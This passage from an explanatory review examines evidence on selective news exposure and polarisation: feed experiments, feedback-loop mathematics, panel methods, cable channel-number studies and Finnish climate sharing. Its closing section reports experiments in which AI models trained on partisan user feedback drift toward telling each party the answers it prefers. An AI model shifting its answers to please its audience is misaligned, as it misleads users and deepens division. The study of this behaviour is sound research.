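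Gauthier and colleagues describe another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Moving these posts changed affective polarisation. Hostile posts may therefore affect how people feel about the other party more than the overall share of like-minded posts does.

### What a null result could mean

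The simplest explanation for Nyhan and colleagues' results is that cutting like-minded posts has no effect on polarisation. Their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.03 that Levy found. They also found no significant effects in 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds. This is strong evidence that changing Facebook's ranking in this way would do little within three months, but much weaker evidence that like-minded news in general has no effect.

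Cutting like-minded posts by a third may have removed few political posts, because only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user sees is political. If that share also applied to the posts that changed, participants lost about four like-minded political posts a day and gained about one from an opposing source. Someone who also watches television and talks to her family might not notice four missing posts. Levy's participants saw roughly two extra posts a day from opposing news outlets, not counting what they saw on their phones. Levy estimates that if people saw equal amounts of like-minded and opposing news on Facebook, the difference in their feelings towards the two parties would shrink by nearly 4 degrees. But if their feeds were only as balanced as the news they read elsewhere, it would shrink by less than 1 degree.

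Three months may also be too short. Removing some like-minded posts for one autumn won't undo opinions that someone has formed over 20 years of watching Fox. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, which would explain why only opinions on current issues changed on X. But Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users, although we might expect newer users to be easier to influence. Broockman and Kalla needed only a month to change some opinions. The length of an experiment therefore probably matters less for opinions about current events than for dislike of the other party.

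Effects can also spread from one user to another. Suppose a changed feed makes people 4 points less hostile, and their conversations make friends in the comparison group 1 point less hostile. Researchers would measure an effect of only 3 points. Levy's participants shared posts from their new outlets, so this can happen. But Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of only about one in 20,000 American Facebook users. If those participants had been spread evenly across the country, someone with 300 friends would have had roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of knowing one, so this kind of spillover can't have lowered the measured effect much.

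A more serious problem is that changing a few feeds doesn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A participant who saw fewer like-minded posts still had friends who saw as many as before and could repeat them in conversation. If Facebook changed every feed, those conversations might change too, and so might what politicians and news outlets chose to post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses simulations to study how the effects of such changes depend on the share of users they cover. Simulated users on a chronological feed engage less overall but spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. However, a simulation can't show how real people's opinions would respond.

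Finally, people may have settled their views before the experiment began, though the size of the change in what they saw explains the Facebook result better. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had heard years of arguments about Donald Trump, so they learned little from one more post for or against him. The opinions that shifted on X included views on the war in Ukraine and on criminal investigations into Trump, where events were still unfolding. But Levy also asked about current events and found no change, and Broockman and Kalla changed the opinions of loyal Fox viewers during the same 2020 campaign that Nyhan and colleagues studied. Settled views could explain the Facebook result on their own only if ordinary Facebook users had firmer opinions than people who watch 14 hours of Fox a week, which seems unlikely. The size of the change also differed greatly between the two studies, since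 25 hours of CNN contain far more unfamiliar news than one extra political post a day.

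## Evidence on whether selection and polarisation feed each other

Most of the field experiments changed people's views only slightly, but small effects could reinforce each other in a spiral. The spiral would matter only if people's views affect which information they choose, that information affects their views, and the product of the two effects is large enough.

### How strong a loop has to be

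Two equations, invented for illustration, show why the product matters. Let $v$ be the voter's distance from neutral, $v_0$ the distance she would keep without any slanted news, and $s$ the slant of the news she reads:

$$v = v_0 + b\,s, \qquad s = a\,v$$

Here $a$ is how strongly her view affects her choice, and $b$ is how strongly slant affects her view. Suppose $v_0$ is 10, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5. She first picks news with a slant of 10, which moves her to 15. She then picks news with a slant of 15, which moves her to 17.5, and after that to 18.75. Each step is half the size of the one before, so she settles at 20. Substituting one equation into the other gives the general rule:

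$$v = \frac{v_0}{1-ab}$$

Her original choice of news would have moved her from 10 to 15 even if she had kept reading the same news, so the feedback loop accounts only for her movement beyond 15.

| $ab$ | Her view if her reading never changes | Her view if her reading follows her view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 or more | 20.0 or more | Grows without limit |

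At $ab = 0.1$, slanted news adds 11 per cent to her distance from neutral, nearly all of it from her original choice. At 0.5, her distance doubles, and the loop accounts for half of the increase.

A survey taken on one day can't detect the loop, because $s = av$ holds whatever the value of $b$.

The rule also depends on how long the influence of news lasts. In these equations, the voter would return to 10 if she gave up slanted news. If each month's news instead added permanently to her existing view, even $ab = 0.1$ would take her from 10 to about 31 within a year.

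### Spirals that don't run away

*Reinforcing Spirals* (Slater, 2007) sets out the best-known theory of such loops, which covers behaviour as well as attitudes. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) describes three patterns the theory allows. In a runaway loop, media use keeps increasing and attitudes keep strengthening, but Slater expected this only for limited periods, for example when an issue suddenly becomes important. In maintenance, each keeps the other high but steady. In homeostasis, which Slater compared to a thermostat, people choose just enough agreeable material to stay comfortable, and soon return to their usual level after a disturbance.

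Surveys can easily miss the effect of slanted news when it maintains a voter's views rather than changing them. Monthly surveys would record no change in a voter who has settled at 20, even though she would be at 10 without slanted news.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers usually test for a spiral with a panel survey like the one in Erie County. Stroud (2010), in *Polarization and Partisan Selective Exposure*, used a large American election survey from 2004 and classified the political leaning of people's newspapers, talk radio, cable news and internet sources. People who used more like-minded sources were more polarised, and her analysis over time indicated that like-minded exposure led to polarisation. She also found weaker evidence that polarisation led to like-minded exposure, which a spiral also requires.

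A common way to analyse a panel is to predict each person's view from her earlier view and her earlier reading:

$$\text{view}_t = m + p\times\text{view}_{t-1} + q\times\text{reading}_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

If $q$ is positive, people who read more partisan news in one month hold more extreme views the next month than people who started with the same views but read less. This is better evidence than a single survey, because later views can't have caused earlier reading. A matching equation predicts how much partisan news people read.

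But $q$ can be positive even when reading has no effect on views. Suppose each person has a fixed level of partisanship, which shows equally in her views and her reading. Her survey answers also vary at random from month to month, by about as much as people's fixed levels differ from each other. Her view and her reading this month are then equally rough guides to her fixed level. The best forecast of her view next month gives each a weight of one third, so $q$ is 0.33. In the equation for reading, this month's view helps predict next month's reading for the same reason. The data therefore seem to show views and reading reinforcing each other, even though neither affects the other.

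Comparing each person with herself avoids this mistake. We ask whether our voter's views were more extreme than usual after a month in which she read more partisan news than usual. In the invented example they weren't, because only random variation remains once we subtract her usual level. Thomas and colleagues compared six statistical models that researchers had used to test Slater's theory. The models gave different results on the same data about adolescents, and some led to wrong conclusions in simulations.

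They also describe a study of teenagers in which the two kinds of comparison gave different results. Teenagers who often used several media at once had more attention problems than other teenagers. But when a teenager did this more than usual, it didn't predict more attention problems later, and attention problems didn't predict more use of several media at once either.

Comparing the same people over time doesn't settle what causes what. A scandal could make a voter read more news and like the other party less, and her friends could influence both. *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral?* (Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2025) includes social influence among the possible reasons why people who trust mainstream media also use it more. A monthly survey may also miss an effect that fades within a week. Comparing people only with themselves also removes each person's usual level of partisanship,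 which 20 years of partisan news could have produced. A six-month panel study can therefore find no spiral even if one had polarised people long before the study began.

Later panel studies on a related question, whether social media leads people to believe falsehoods, found small effects or none. Garrett (2019), in *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, surveyed Americans three times during each of the 2012 and 2016 campaigns and compared each person's answers over time. In 2012, using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama, especially among strong partisans, but had no effect on beliefs about his Republican opponent. In 2016, social media use had no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues.

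Garrett also worked on two newer panels, which Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) describe in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. They surveyed people five times around the 2020 election and seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also had records of social media use on computers, phones and tablets for 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel. Before each survey, they picked true and false stories that had recently been popular on social media, then asked participants which were true. Participants averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

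In the tracking data, time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram made no detectable difference to these scores, even among people who called the platform their most important source of news. When Li and colleagues used self-reports, heavier use of YouTube was associated with slightly better scores in both panels, and heavier use of Twitter was in one. These associations did not appear in the tracking data, so they probably reflect errors in what people report.

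This is good evidence against the idea that time on social media makes most people worse at telling true from false. It is much weaker evidence about whether selection and polarisation feed each other, because Li and colleagues measured how long people spent on a platform, not how one-sided the content was, and because people can grow further apart politically without believing anything false.

### Channel numbers as a natural experiment

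Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to separate viewers' taste for a channel from the channel's effect on them. American cable companies give the same channel different numbers in different places. Viewers often start from the popular channels with low numbers and flick upwards, so more of them stop at Fox News when it is on channel 25 than when it is on channel 65. Fox's number depended largely on when the local company upgraded its equipment and which slots were free. If the number is unrelated to local politics, it raises Fox viewing in some places more or less at random.

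Moving Fox about 14 places closer to the start added roughly 2.5 minutes of viewing per person per week. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that those minutes raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. Dividing one number by the other gives the effect of watching:

$$\frac{0.3\text{ points}}{2.5\text{ minutes}} = 0.12\text{ points per minute, or about 7 points per hour}$$

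The researchers checked in several ways whether Fox had lower channel numbers in places where people already liked it. Its numbers were not lower in places that had voted or donated more Republican in 1996, before the channel was widely available. Fox's local cable number also didn't predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched it. Satellite companies use one national channel list, so a link would have suggested that Fox's cable number depended on local demand.

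The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.3-point estimate runs from almost zero to about 0.6, and it includes zero when only places in the same county are compared. The estimate also covers only people whose viewing depends on the channel number. They probably have weaker political loyalties than regular Fox viewers, so they may be easier to persuade. The estimated effect for MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, was close to zero and imprecise.

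The correlation between watching Fox and voting Republican reflects both viewers' taste for news that matches their views and Fox's persuasion of its viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers to estimate persuasion, then chose the strength of taste that best explained the rest of the correlation. They estimate that a typical viewer whose views match Fox's is about 45 per cent more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC. Taste here includes trust as well as enjoyment, as it does in Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula.

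For someone who watches one channel for $T$ hours a week, their rule for how views change over a year, leaving out random shocks, is

$$\text{new view} = \frac{\text{old view} + k\,T\times\text{channel's position}}{1+k\,T}$$

They estimated $k$ at 0.052. A viewer who watches one hour a week therefore moves about 5 per cent of the way to the channel's position in a year, and 40 per cent in ten years. At five hours a week, she would move about 90 per cent of the way in ten years.

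Martin and Yurukoglu then simulated ten years of viewing by 10,000 people who preferred like-minded news and were also persuaded by what they watched. The viewers started in a single broad group but began to form two, one near Fox and one between MSNBC and CNN. An index of polarisation rose from 0.279 to 0.286. Without the preference for like-minded news, the index rose only to 0.282 and most viewers stayed in one group, which drifted to the right because people of all political views now watched Fox.

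Selection therefore accounts for more than half of the simulated rise. But this comparison doesn't isolate the feedback loop, because viewers who picked a channel at the start and never switched would also move apart. To measure the loop, Martin and Yurukoglu would have needed a third simulation in which viewers' choices depended only on their starting views.

They compared the simulated rise with survey data on Americans' political opinions, where the same index rose by about 0.004 per decade. They conclude in one part of the article that cable news can account for all of this increase, and in another that it explains about two-thirds. Both figures are uncertain because the confidence interval for the rise in the survey data includes zero. The index was far higher in the House of Representatives, at about 0.45, than among the public.

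Two of their assumptions matter especially for a spiral. The first, that people never react against a channel, fits later experiments, which mostly found no backlash. The second, that a channel's influence lasts until something else moves the viewer, is harder to reconcile with Broockman and Kalla's Fox viewers, who returned to their earlier beliefs after the payments to watch CNN stopped. If influence fades that quickly, adding it up over ten years exaggerates the total effect. The same problem may also inflate Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate that removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.5 points in 2000 but 6.3 points in 2008, although Fox's growing audience and its move to the right also explain part of that increase.

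### Outlets that follow their audiences

The channels' positions are fixed in this simulation, so persuasion can't move viewers beyond the positions of the channels they watch. A spiral could go further if the channels moved too. MSNBC, for example, had no obvious slant in its first ten years, then moved left from about 2006.

A channel may change its slant for reasons other than following its viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have gained viewers by moving towards the centre. In 2008, this would have added about 35 minutes to the roughly one hour per week that people spent watching it. Fox may still have had a business reason for its slant, since most of its revenue comes from cable companies' fees, and they probably pay more for a channel that differs from its rivals. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers move apart for a similar reason.

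In *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, Malkamäki and Gronow (2026) compared four explanations for growing division over climate change in Finland. One was audience capture, in which an outlet changes its coverage to suit a vocal or demanding part of its audience. Finnish news outlets mostly don't line up with parties, so American-style partisan channels can't explain the division. The researchers studied 107,005 Twitter posts linking to climate news between 2015 and 2023, and used retweets to divide the 10,646 people who wrote them into a conservative right, a liberal left and a moderate right.

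The table shows one result for each explanation. The figures for article choice and emotional tone compare the conservative right with the liberal left.

| Explanation | What the figure measures | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience capture | Share of active conservative-right users who posted a tabloid article | 34% | 41% |
| Selective exposure | How far the two groups posted different articles from the same outlet (−1 to 1) | −0.21 | 0.16 |
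| Biased emotional response | Chance that the groups differed in emotional tone about the same article | 66% | 83% |
| Sorting | How well groups of users who shared the same climate articles matched the political groups (1 is a perfect match) | About 0 | About 0.05 |

Malkamäki and Gronow see strong support for audience capture, moderate support for biased emotional responses, partial support for selective exposure and weak support for sorting. The selective exposure result is uncertain, and the groups in the other pairs still mostly posted the same articles. Emotional differences became more common but hardly any larger, and only 11 per cent of posts had a detectable emotional tone. The match between climate sharing and political group reached 0.11 in 2021, then fell again.

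These figures give only limited support for audience capture, because they show which outlets people posted, not what the outlets published. Conservative users could have turned to tabloids without any tabloid changing its coverage, which would be ordinary selective exposure. The figures also don't look like a growing spiral, since conservative users' tabloid posting peaked around the 2019 election and their posting of mainstream news rose from 41 to 48 per cent over the whole period. Malkamäki and Gronow acknowledge that they can't tell whether outlets or audiences moved first. A direct test would compare what an outlet published before and after its audience changed.

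### AI models that learn from their users

Such a test is easier with AI models, because researchers can train identical copies on feedback from different audiences. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers. If Democrats and Republicans choose different models, as they tended to in the experiment described earlier, each model may learn from a different audience. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

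In their simulation, user $i$ has a fixed political position $x_i$ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and model $m$ has a position $z_m$ on the same scale. The chance that the user picks the model is

$$P_{im} = \frac{e^{U_{im}}}{\sum_k e^{U_{ik}}}, \qquad U_{im} = -\alpha\,|x_i - z_m| + \rho\,h_{im}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much users care about political fit. The term $h_{im}$ is 1 if she used that model last time and 0 otherwise, so $\rho$ is the pull of habit. After each round, the model moves towards the average feedback from its own users, $\bar f_m$:

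$$z_m^{\text{new}} = z_m + \eta\,(\bar f_m - z_m) - \lambda z_m$$

The parameter $\eta$ is how quickly the model learns from its users, and $\lambda$ is how strongly its developer pulls it back towards neutral.

Suppose there are only two models, at −0.05 and 0.05, with half the users at −0.4 and half at 0.4. Let $\alpha = 4$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and ignore habit. Right-leaning users pick the right-leaning model 60 per cent of the time. Its audience therefore averages about 0.08, which is further right than the model, so the model moves slightly to the right. That attracts a more one-sided audience, and the two models settle at about −0.26 and 0.26. If $\alpha$ is 2, the audience averages only 0.04, and the models move towards each other.

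The threshold works like the earlier one for $ab$. For small differences between these two models, the equivalent of $ab$ is $0.4\alpha \times \eta/(\eta+\lambda)$. It is 1.33 when $\alpha$ is 4, so the gap grows, and 0.67 when $\alpha$ is 2, so the gap shrinks. The gap stops growing at 0.26 because a model can't move past the audience it learns from.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models for 100 rounds. With $\alpha = 4$, small initial differences between the models grew. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among the models, the differences largely disappeared. But $\alpha = 4$ is near the top of their plausible range of about 1 to 4. The gap between the parties' choices in the human experiment could mean that users care a lot about small political differences, or that they care less but see bigger differences. The models spread apart in only some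 of these plausible cases.

To test whether feedback pushes models apart, the researchers trained pairs of identical copies of three fairly small open models. In each pair, one copy learned from a simulated audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 per cent Republican. For each question, each simulated person preferred the answer that had the most support among members of their party in real surveys.

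They then asked each pair 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. On average over five runs, the two copies chose different answers to 12 per cent of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also diverged on whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training, such as foreign policy, but the other two models' copies did so less consistently.

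The 90–10 split is deliberately extreme, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the training. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4 per cent of the questions. Some of the divergence may also be random, because the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on the same mix of users for comparison.

In a separate experiment with a smaller version of Qwen, they replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population:

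| Feedback from the general population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Pooling nearly removed the divergence. The remaining 3.8 per cent gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes, since both copies were now learning from the same population. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Pooling would also be harder if the audiences belonged to rival companies, which have little reason to share feedback.

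A single model can also learn to answer each side differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, and the model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions. This could reduce the pressure for models to separate along party lines, because users wouldn't need to switch models to get answers they agree with, but each side would still get different answers.

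Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people respond to the differences that feedback creates. In the human experiment, participants chose among existing chatbots, which also differ in style, quality and reputation. The researchers suggest letting people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. If Democrats and Republicans still chose different copies, that would show that people respond to these differences, the untested step in the loop between models and audiences. It still wouldn't show that people become more polarised, because the simulated users' views never change. Testing that would require assigning people to one copy or the other for several months and measuring their opinions before and after.
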